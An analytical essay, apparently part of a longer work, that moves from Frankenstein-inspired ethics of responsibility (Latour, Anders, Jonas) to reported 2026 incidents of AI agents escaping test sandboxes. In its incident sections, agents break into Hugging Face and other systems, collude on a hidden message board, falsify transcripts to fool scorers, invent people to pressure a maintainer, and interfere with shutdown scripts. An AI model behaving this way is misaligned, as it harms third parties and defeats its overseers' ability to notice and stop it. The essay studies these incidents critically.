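Winner turned to AI forty years later in Resilience's *Frankenstein* (2017). He argued that the pursuit of power comes first and a sense of responsibility comes late, if at all. Hundreds of researchers had signed an open letter asking for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial", and Winner thought it read like a request for proposals that Victor Frankenstein might have sent to his colleagues. He complained that hardly anyone who warned about AI wanted to halt it. That is no longer true, given the 2023 letter asking for a pause and the bill to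 ban superintelligence.

### Latour and continued care

The French sociologist Bruno Latour reads the novel in much the same way but reaches a far more cheerful conclusion. In *Love Your Monsters* (2012), he argues that Victor's crime was to abandon the creature, and that people go wrong when they fail to love and care for their technologies as they would their children. He was writing for environmentalists and wanted them to stop apologising for human intervention in nature.

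Latour argues that mastery brings more attachments to look after, and that unintended consequences are the most normal thing in the world. His example is the French national park, which has post offices, roads and subsidised cows, and needs constant work to stay natural enough for tourists. Modern people, he says, expect mastery to free them from worry, so each unintended consequence scandalises them and they conclude that they should never have acted. He adds that even the Christian God did not abandon his creation when it went wrong.

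Latour applies this to the precautionary principle, the rule that a government may act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. France adopted it partly because of a disaster in the 1980s, when officials waited for experts to agree and hundreds of patients received blood contaminated with the AIDS virus. Latour takes the principle to mean that "unexpected consequences are attached to their initiators", who must follow them all the way through. Some people instead think it forbids any new technology until someone proves it harmless.

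Clive Hamilton, an Australian critic of Latour, responds in *Love Your Scapegoats* by changing the plot. In his version, Victor is only a nervous assistant, and the real maker is his chemistry teacher, who glories in the monster rather than running away. This criticism is fair when applied to AI, because the large AI companies have not abandoned their products. They update them constantly and want people to use them more. A company can give a product its full attention and still focus on the wrong things, such as how many people subscribe.

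The comparison with children is also problematic, because parents usually have a child in order to love it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) contrasts this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, that creates a conscious AI called Emma for its own purposes. The company can foresee that training Emma to be safe will harm her, and it may have to create and destroy many failed versions first. If that is right, creating her may be wrong however attentive the company is afterwards. The argument matters only if an AI system can have a welfare of its own. The preprint *Steward, but not care for, artificial intelligence* denies this, arguing that such systems have nothing at stake, and calls caring for them a category error.

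Latour could drop the word "love" without losing much, since even a bridge, which has no feelings, needs inspectors. It would be harder for him to drop the assumption that makers will be able to see the consequences of their work in time to act on them. Two German-born philosophers, both former students of Martin Heidegger, thought modern technology had made this assumption unsafe.

### Anders and the Promethean gap

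In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), Günther Anders described a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. He later wrote that we cannot imagine the things we make, and that utopians have the opposite problem.

Anders had the atomic bomb in mind. An aircrew can kill a hundred thousand people in a morning, but no one can grieve for that many, and each man's part may be as ordinary as reporting the weather. That was Claude Eatherly's job over Hiroshima, and guilt troubled him for years. Anders wrote to him and thought his distress far healthier than everyone else's calm. He wanted people to deliberately stretch their imagination and feelings until they could take in what they were doing.

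AI's makers talk about disaster constantly, which makes AI seem a poor example of the gap. Hubinger of Anthropic has estimated the probability of human extinction. But Anders also described a gap between doing and feeling, and he would probably say that a percentage helps people avoid imagining the disaster. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction and then goes back to work has not obviously taken in what he said. It is hard to say what would count as taking it in, though, and if only resigning would, then Anders has assumed that the work is wrong.

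Pinker, by contrast, objects to disaster stories because he thinks people imagine catastrophes too easily. Both views may be right about different harms. A robot uprising is easy to picture because films have shown it many times. It is much harder to picture a model with hundreds of millions of users giving one in a thousand of them a slightly wrong answer about medicines. Makers who rely on imagination to decide which harms to guard against may therefore overlook such errors while preparing for an uprising.

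### Jonas and the worse forecast

Hans Jonas accepted that people cannot foresee what their technology will do, and he asked how they should act in the meantime. *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979) takes a parent's duty to a newborn child as the pattern for all responsibility. His view resembles Latour's, but it doesn't require anyone to love the machine, because for Jonas the helpless party is future humanity, which cannot protect itself from decisions made now.

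His rule is that when an action could destroy humanity or ruin what is valuable in human life, a forecast of doom should count for more than a forecast of bliss. He gives several reasons:

- Evolution works by small steps and can afford many mistakes, while modern technology takes large steps and may not survive one.
- People are free to take the first step with a new technology, but it then gathers momentum and becomes harder to correct.
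- Human beings already have something worth keeping, so they have more to lose than a gambler who starts with nothing.

Jonas adds that a person may risk the whole existence of other people only to prevent an equally great evil, not to improve their lives. He thinks fear is useful here because people often discover what they value by imagining its loss.

The usual objection is that this would forbid far too much. People can imagine almost any invention ending in ruin, and they can imagine the same of doing without it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing because they forbid both an action and the regulation that would prevent it.

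An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a new AI system built without disaster is worth 100 if a company builds it now and 60 if the company first spends ten years on safety, while total loss is worth −1,000. Never building the system brings no benefit and still carries some risk, perhaps because of a pandemic the system would have helped to stop.

| Choice | Chance of total loss | Benefit otherwise | Expected value |
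|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Build now | 5% | 100 | 45.0 |
| Build in ten years | 2% | 60 | 38.8 |
| Never build | 3% | 0 | −30.0 |

Maximizing expected value means building now. A crude version of Jonas's rule, which rejects any choice that might end in total loss, rules out all three choices and so gives no guidance. Another version picks the choice that makes total loss least likely, which is waiting ten years. This keeps most of what Jonas wanted without forbidding everything, and it requires only a judgement about how the choices compare in danger, not exact probabilities. Maximizing expected value also favours waiting ten years once total loss is valued below about −1,200, so much of the disagreement with Jonas is about how bad the end of humanity would be.

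The rule is still harsh on people with illnesses that AI might help to cure. Andreessen's argument that slowing AI down causes deaths would not persuade Jonas, because humanity would survive those deaths.

The argument for founding OpenAI was that worse people would otherwise build the technology. This is harder for Jonas to reject, because his exception for preventing a great evil seems to allow it. Whether the exception applies depends on whether a new competitor makes the others more careful or makes everyone hurry, and that can't be settled by a rule of ethics because it is a question about how companies behave.

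### What an AI company would owe

Latour's view would require a company to watch its models for as long as anyone uses them, and to pay for enough people to do it. American law has a precedent, which *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses to define a duty of care. In 1932 a court held a tug owner at fault for lacking a working radio that could have received storm warnings, although most other tugs had none either. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this to AI and argues that a developer who has safety logs must act on them. Since the owner lost because he had no working radio, the case arguably supports a stronger rule, that a company should not escape liability by keeping no logs. That rule would also address the officials Winner describes, who arrange not to know.

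A developer sued for negligence may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns against letting developers claim that they can accurately predict AI's benefits but not its harms. Developers may also blame a user who tampered with the system. The paper would accept this excuse only if the user made a sophisticated attack on the safeguards, not if the safeguards were weak to begin with.

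Some writers think that neither care nor payment is enough if the company judges its own conduct. Milam's 2026 essay *Stealing Fire is the Easy Part* contrasts Mary Shelley's Victor with the heroic Prometheus of her husband Percy's *Prometheus Unbound*. Milam thinks they differ in whether the maker answers to anyone else. Milam, who has worked for fusion energy companies, considers fusion a better model because a fusion company cannot decide alone when a reactor is safe enough. She admits that fusion had an easier time, with decades before any product and an existing regulator to take charge. Outside oversight of AI has so far been more erratic. Milam describes how users lost access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models three days after launch, following a government directive, and compares the government to a clumsy Zeus.

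Latour and Winner both imply a duty to withdraw a dangerous product, but Winner explains why withdrawal may fail in practice. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Users were attached to the old model, and nobody had claimed it was dangerous in the way a runaway agent might be. A company that takes withdrawal seriously could not publish the model for download and would have to make sure its customers could manage without it. It could test this with planned interruptions of the kind Winner suggests.

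Jonas would go further and have a company refuse to build a system at all if building it made the worst outcome more likely. Victor comes close to following Jonas's rule when he destroys the creature's half-made companion. He reasons that she never agreed to the creature's promise to live far from people, and that any children the two had might threaten the human race. Given what Victor knows, the decision is defensible, though readers who see only neglect in the novel usually count it as another cruelty. But it comes too late to help with the creature he has already made. Similarly, an AI company that decided against building its next model would still have to monitor, repair or withdraw the ones people were already using.

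## Whether makers do lose control of AI systems

A company can monitor, repair or withdraw a model only while it controls that model. According to three of the five claims, this control is incomplete: the makers of AI cannot fully foresee or direct what it does, nobody can stop or recall it, and the harm is the machine's own doing. Until the summer of 2026, the evidence for these claims came mostly from staged tests and small accidents. Since then, companies and governments have published detailed accounts of AI agents that broke into other people's computers.

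Loss of control here means that a system acts outside what its makers authorised and they cannot promptly notice, correct or stop it. An accident in July 2025 met only the first half of this definition. The investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin then restored it.

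### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, sealed-off virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the most the models could do.

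Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up. They found a way to leave messages for one another on a service inside OpenAI's network, then found a way out to the internet and looked for help with the test.

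OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

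There had been warnings for two months. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and by the end of the month an internal team had seen such messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but, according to OpenAI's technical report, advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The agents' traffic knocked out the service on 4 July. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the agents' message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

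The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face caught them and closed the security holes. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), still not knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, when agents were also breaking into its research systems, and a day later staff connected them to the Hugging Face break-in. By then OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet for more than a week and a half.

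The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of finding each other, so they did not need an answer key. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the test. The agents had gathered from a published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fake a legitimate success or alter the record of what they had done. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

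This account of the agents' aims is an interpretation of a very large amount of text. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week of activity, and used AI tools for much of the reading, though they say these tools are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

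### Three other cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 6 of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Each test described a fictional target and asked the model to break in and find a flag. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, had misunderstood each other.

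The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, but continued. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real. The earliest run was in April, and nobody noticed any of them until late July.

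The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found problems in its own testing that same week. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused to accept the change. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped.

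In the fourth case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine, not to take a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline from documents that the Australian government released on 23 November. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from a health institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It broke in and retrieved public and non-public files. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

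| Case | The task it was set, or another aim? | Makers' own errors | Could they stop it once they knew? | Who was harmed? | Closest kind of tale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A pass on the test, though some agents put the group's work before their own task | Unsolvable tasks, no live monitoring of the agents' reasoning, warnings not followed up | Yes, but shutting down every copy took ten days | Hugging Face, OpenAI and customers of other online services | Wish, with some of the creature tale |
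| Anthropic's tests, April to July 2026 | The task | Internet access left open while the instructions denied it | Yes, Anthropic halted all its hacking tests the same day | Three organisations, and others that ran the package | Wish |
| AISI's tests, July 2026 | The task | Open internet access, some misworded tasks, no live monitoring | Yes, within about an hour | Nobody, as far as AISI could find, though agents tried to deceive real people | Wish |
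| Medicare portal, June 2026 | The task | An agent without the usual safeguards, found out weeks later | Nothing was left to stop | The Australian government | Wish |

### What the systems were trying to do

Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI concluded that its agents acted as they did to complete the challenge. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this "genie behavior", which likens it to the tales about wishes. The misspecified objective was the test score, which measured whether the agents passed and nothing else the testers cared about.

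But these agents often had enough information to know better. A current model writes out its reasoning as it works, and OpenAI has published extracts. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and that it had a goal to reach. Another held back because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then treated it as permission when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents looked at the message board, called the activity unethical and took no part.

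Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", told CNN that the agents were amoral rather than evil and "didn't know they're cheating" (reported in Egan's *Godfather of AI*). He spoke before OpenAI published the extracts, which are hard to reconcile with his claim that the agents didn't know. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives a model, but an agent that produces the words "arguably unauthorized" has some concept of authorization. The reply to Pinker in an earlier section was that a machine could understand what people want without acting on it, which happened here many times in one week.

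The Hugging Face case most resembles a creature tale when agents put the group first. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments so that the others could learn from the results. Some stopped reasoning about their task and collected passwords and access that might be useful. Omohundro argued that systems will gather resources whatever their goal is, and in this case the goal was only to pass an exam.

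OpenAI also traced these habits to its own training. Sometimes a model in training got round a restriction, finished its task that way and received a reward, which made it likelier to do the same again. The rate of such probing rose over the course of a training run that helped to produce the model behind most of the attack. The fourth claim, that the harm is the machine's own doing, is therefore true in a narrow sense. No person picked Hugging Face as a target or wanted anyone to attack it. But people at OpenAI had set the impossible tasks and rewarded the persistence, so the claim can't be used to excuse them. (Whether they should pay without proof of carelessness is the question about the tiger's keeper.)

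### Faulty tests or stronger systems

Geoffrey Hinton thinks escapes will become more common because AI systems are improving. At a conference in Las Vegas in August, he said that as AI gets smarter, people will see "more and more ability to escape control" and won't be able to contain it simply by outthinking it. He has put the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. But at the same event he said people might still be able to make AI care about them, "because we're still in control".

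Sceptics can point to a human mistake in every row of the table. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on this test. It says the version it was using by late August, which it had improved with hindsight from the investigation, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Hamiel (2026) wrote *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* two days after OpenAI's announcement, and asked his colleagues in computer security to put things in perspective.

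Another security expert, Marcus Hutchins, went further and called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* His suspicion was reasonable in July, but the victim had disclosed the attack before OpenAI did and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, had reported it to the police. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that its staff had let the test run on after an alarm, which a publicity stunt would have left out.

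Faulty tests explain some of this behaviour, but three details do not fit that explanation well. The Medicare agent had a research task and no instruction to attack anything. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went after real people even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising that its target was real, so the false statement in its instructions can't be the whole reason.

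The mistakes also matter more than they used to, because an oversight that did little harm with a weaker model can do serious harm with a more capable one. AISI says that it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Both the human error and the newer model's capabilities help explain what went wrong. People will go on making mistakes of this kind, so a safety plan that works only when nobody makes one is a poor plan, and this part of Hinton's argument seems right.

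It is much less clear whether better models are also more *inclined* to break out. In Anthropic's three incidents, only the newest model stopped on its own, which the company cautiously reads as a sign that more advanced models respond better, but three cases are too few to show a trend. Mythos 5 was newer than Opus 4.7, and at AISI it misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The figure for Claude models in Anthropic's review was about one in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable, because AISI set a very hard challenge, gave the agents open internet access and counted failed attempts. The gap does suggest that test conditions affect the result at least as much as the choice of model.

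Even if the rate falls, the number of incidents may not. If safeguards were to cut Anthropic's figure a hundredfold, to one in 2.35 million, a company whose agents performed 100 million tasks a month would still have about 43 break-ins a month. Gary Marcus, who has spent years arguing that people overrate language models, agrees with Hinton on this point, and in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* he expects more incidents of the same type.

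In 2019, Pinker reassured readers that no AI program had yet made a move against its own lab. He could not say so today, because in July 2026 agents obtained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. His explanation that intelligent systems need not seek power has held up better, since the agents were trying to get a passing score and showed no interest in running OpenAI. But the programs of 2019 could not have broken into a lab whatever their goals were, so their clean record was never much evidence of how stronger systems would behave.

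### Noticing and stopping

This record counts against the third claim, that nobody can stop AI. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alarm. OpenAI halted ExploitGym shortly after it began investigating its own alarm. Shutting down the whole family of models took until 23 July, and staff shut down another copy that turned up later on 29 July. None of the four accounts describes an agent that kept running once its makers had moved to shut it down.

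Laboratory results are slightly more worrying. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 model some math problems and warned it that a script would soon shut it down. The model interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the interference disappeared when they stated clearly in the instructions that the shutdown took priority over the math problems. This is evidence against the idea that the model wanted to survive, but a shutdown mechanism that depends on careful wording is not very reliable.

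The makers mainly had trouble noticing what their systems had done. OpenAI did not find the Medicare break-in of 19 June until at some point before 12 August, in a review that covered billions of runs. It then waited until 10 September to tell the Australian government, by emailing a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without that email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also called OpenAI's response "not good enough", and that the company had by then informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents.

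In early July, OpenAI had a working off switch but did not know it needed to use it, much like Wiener's patient who gets no signals from his limbs. This fits the definition of loss of control because OpenAI could not *promptly* notice the problem, even though it easily regained control once it did. Staff had even answered the 27 June alarm, but they did not understand what it meant.

Agents may also make their actions harder to detect. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its scorers and monitors read, and that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety told the Los Angeles Times that later systems might be able to cover their tracks so well that nobody sees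 the problem until it is too late. The falsified transcripts give his concern some support, although these agents described their deceptions openly in their written reasoning.

Stopping a run does not undo its effects. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. At OpenAI on 19 July, agents in a separate test picked up keys that earlier agents had left behind.

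### The pauses and the shelved release

Companies have also stopped work on a larger scale. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July. In August, OpenAI paused part of the training of models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI describes the cost and delay as significant.

The next failure came within a month, on 20 September, when an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other work in which its most capable models use tools. Tangermann (2026), in *It's Starting to Look Like Frontier AI Labs Will Be Taken Down*, adds that the company had just admitted that its models had accessed "dozens of third parties", including American government agencies. OpenAI then shelved the October release of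 GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that Altman discussed with *Vanity Fair*. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions are good evidence that makers can stop when they choose to. The September escape weakens Pinker's hope that companies will tame AI by learning from small failures, because it came after OpenAI had announced tighter controls on this kind of access. The shelved release supports that hope, since OpenAI tested a product, disliked the result and gave up the sale. But nobody outside OpenAI forced it to, and a company with a rival close behind might decide differently. Khoja thinks governments could force companies to stop, and says that calling the situation inevitable is "at best a bluff".

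A pause cannot recall a model that the public has already downloaded, and OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities of its July agents. The third claim would be true of such models.

Defenders may still want those models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead.

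### From a break-in to extinction

None of these incidents establishes that AI could wipe out humanity. In a 2025 study of extinction risk, Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running with nobody left to maintain it.

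The record of 2026 contains clear signs of only one of these, deception, and the most ambitious attempt at it failed against a single careful volunteer. No agent had the aim. The agents reached databases and servers but no weapons, laboratories or power stations. As for independence, Mythos 5 once needed a phone number to open an email account, tried several ways to get the money to buy the number, and failed at all of them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped when their test runs ended.

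Extinction is also an extreme standard. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. That would be the worst disaster in history, but not extinction. The RAND study therefore rules out little, which limits how reassuring it is.

People more worried than Vermeer can reply that his first requirement is too strict. The agents damaged Hugging Face without aiming to, and a far more capable system might likewise destroy something people need to live while pursuing some other goal. This is a fair point about aims, but the other three requirements still apply. Harm on that scale would take time, and people would have to fail to notice it or be unable to respond.

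Another reply is that failing to think of a route to extinction proves little. A beginner at chess can be confident that a grandmaster will beat him without knowing how. The RAND researchers allow for this when they decline to rule extinction out. But a grandmaster needs only skill to win, whereas a machine would also need factories, materials and people to move things, and humans could try to switch it off.

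Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. Taken literally, the second part was proved wrong about three weeks later, when the agent in OpenAI's September training run got out. It would be more worrying if the reports stopped while the agents kept improving, because that could mean either that the companies had fixed the problem or that they could no longer see it. Outsiders could tell which only if someone independent planted known violations in the tests and checked whether the companies' monitors caught them.

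## What the record of earlier warnings shows

A period without disaster after a warning is hard to interpret for older technologies too. Sceptics point to predicted disasters that never happened and expect predictions of an AI disaster to fail as well. The social scientist Ryan Briggs made a wider version of this argument, which also counts failed religious prophecies. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, by Cold Button Issues, gives one common reply, that arguments for catastrophe are now more sophisticated and therefore more likely to be right. But sophisticated people have raised false alarms too, so a fairer test looks only at warnings with a technical basis.

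| What people feared | Who gave the warning | What people did | What happened | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An atomic bomb sets the air on fire | Edward Teller, 1942 | Calculated whether it could | The air did not burn | Wrong |
| Nuclear war destroys civilisation | Atomic scientists, from 1945 | Signed treaties, but also built far more bombs | No nuclear war so far, and some close calls | Open |
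| Altered bacteria spread a new disease | Paul Berg and other biologists, 1974 | Paused, then took strict precautions | No such disease | Heeded, probably exaggerated |
| Tiny self-copying machines consume all life ("grey goo") | Eric Drexler, 1986 | Very little | Nobody has built one | Open, but remote |
| Computers fail on 1 January 2000 | Programmers, then governments | Repaired them, for about $100 billion in the US alone | Minor faults | Heeded, partly exaggerated |
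| Industrial gases destroy the ozone layer | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, 1974 | Phased the gases out from 1987 | A hole over Antarctica, which is slowly closing | Right, and heeded |

### False alarms

Teller worried that the heat of an atomic explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the heat this released would spread the reaction around the planet. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division.

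Hot air also loses energy as radiation, so the physicists had to work out whether the reactions would produce energy faster than the air lost it. Where they were unsure, Teller and Emil Konopinski chose assumptions that made disaster more likely. They supposed, for instance, that nitrogen nuclei might react every time they collided. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, though at the worst point only by a factor of about 1.6. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the 1946 summary of this work, according to which only a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres could heat the air enough for ignition to be a concern. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that the oceans would ignite only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb had a yield of 20 million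 megatons.

Teller's warning was wrong, and checking it took only some physicists' time. But in March 1954, American scientists miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. They expected about 6 megatons, and it released 15 because a form of lithium they had treated as inert also fueled the reaction. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two calculations in *The Precipice* (2020), as a reason not to trust such work completely when everyone's life depends on it.

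People can also raise a false alarm by trusting the record too much. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, officials expected an epidemic partly because no new strain had ever appeared without causing one. The government set out to vaccinate 200 million people and reached 40 million. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but other officials thought it would then take too long to distribute.

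Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in health and environmental regulation that critics had called false alarms, and agreed with the critics about only four. The risk was real in roughly a third of the cases, including acid rain, which American government scientists found had damaged high-altitude spruce forests. The evidence was still uncertain in another third.

The figure of four makes false alarms look rarer than they are, because Hansen and Tickner counted only those that led a government to impose some measure. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism frightened many British parents out of using it, but no government restricted the vaccine, so the claim does not count. The study is better evidence for a narrower point, that people often call a warning false while the matter is still undecided.

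### Warnings that people acted on

After a flood, a dam that engineers repaired in time looks just like a dam that never needed repair. Telling them apart requires either a measurement of the crack from before the repair or a similar dam that nobody repaired.

Measurements bore out the warning about ozone. Molina and Rowland calculated in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift upwards and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above its station had fallen by more than a third, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production. NASA scientists later simulated a world without that agreement and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would have gone by 2065. The damage was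 already under way when governments acted, so the fact that the disaster never came doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

The Year 2000 bug comes closer to offering a case where the problem was left unrepaired. Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. They expected owners to replace the machines long before it mattered, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. In June 1998 the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, did not know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. By March 1999 he and his vice-chairman expected a bump in the United States and the worst trouble abroad. Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* notes their particular concern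 about Russian nuclear power and missile systems.

Other countries had surprisingly little Y2K disruption, though many had started their repairs late. This is the best evidence that people exaggerated the danger. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) offers several explanations: late starters had copied the repairs of others, some had set their clocks back, and many had staff ready to run things by hand. Also, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, listed no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many. Bennett told the Senate that some people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

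The committee, which had spent two years urging people to prepare, judged the American spending necessary. The software problem was real, but the committee also published a figure that weakens its case. Experts had predicted that 2 to 3 per cent of the chips embedded in machinery would fail, but tests in late 1999 put the rate at 0.001 per cent, which means the prediction was at least 2,000 times too high.

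Biologists directly tested the danger of recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments because, for example, bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume all but a few experiments, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The precautions for riskier experiments included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as evidence of safety accumulated. In one test, researchers gave mice live bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice did not become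 infected.

James Watson signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. He had a point, since the feared diseases never appeared, even after the rules became much looser. But nobody had done the mouse experiment when he signed, and the pause lasted only months. The Asilomar meeting also left out biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was secretly working on at the time.

### Warnings that are still open

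The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that some nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years, meaning in an attack or by accident rather than in tests. He was wrong about the certainty and the date. His broader warning, that a nuclear war could happen and would be ruinous, still holds, because nine countries have about 12,000 warheads between them. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. Historians disagree about how close this came to war, since other people would have had to approve a launch.

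Nobody knows exactly how bad a nuclear war would be. Early estimates were rough. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earths Atmosphere*, Reines (1947) calculated how much radioactivity many explosions would leave in the air, and thought his answer was probably accurate only to within a factor of 20.

A disaster can also fall short of a prophecy and still be enormous. After 1918, governments feared that another world war would destroy civilisation, so they set up the League of Nations and signed a treaty limiting warships. As Palladium points out, some writers correctly foresaw the bombing of cities, though they overestimated how much it would achieve. The Second World War killed more than 50 million people, but sceptics can still count the prophecy as failed because civilisation survived.

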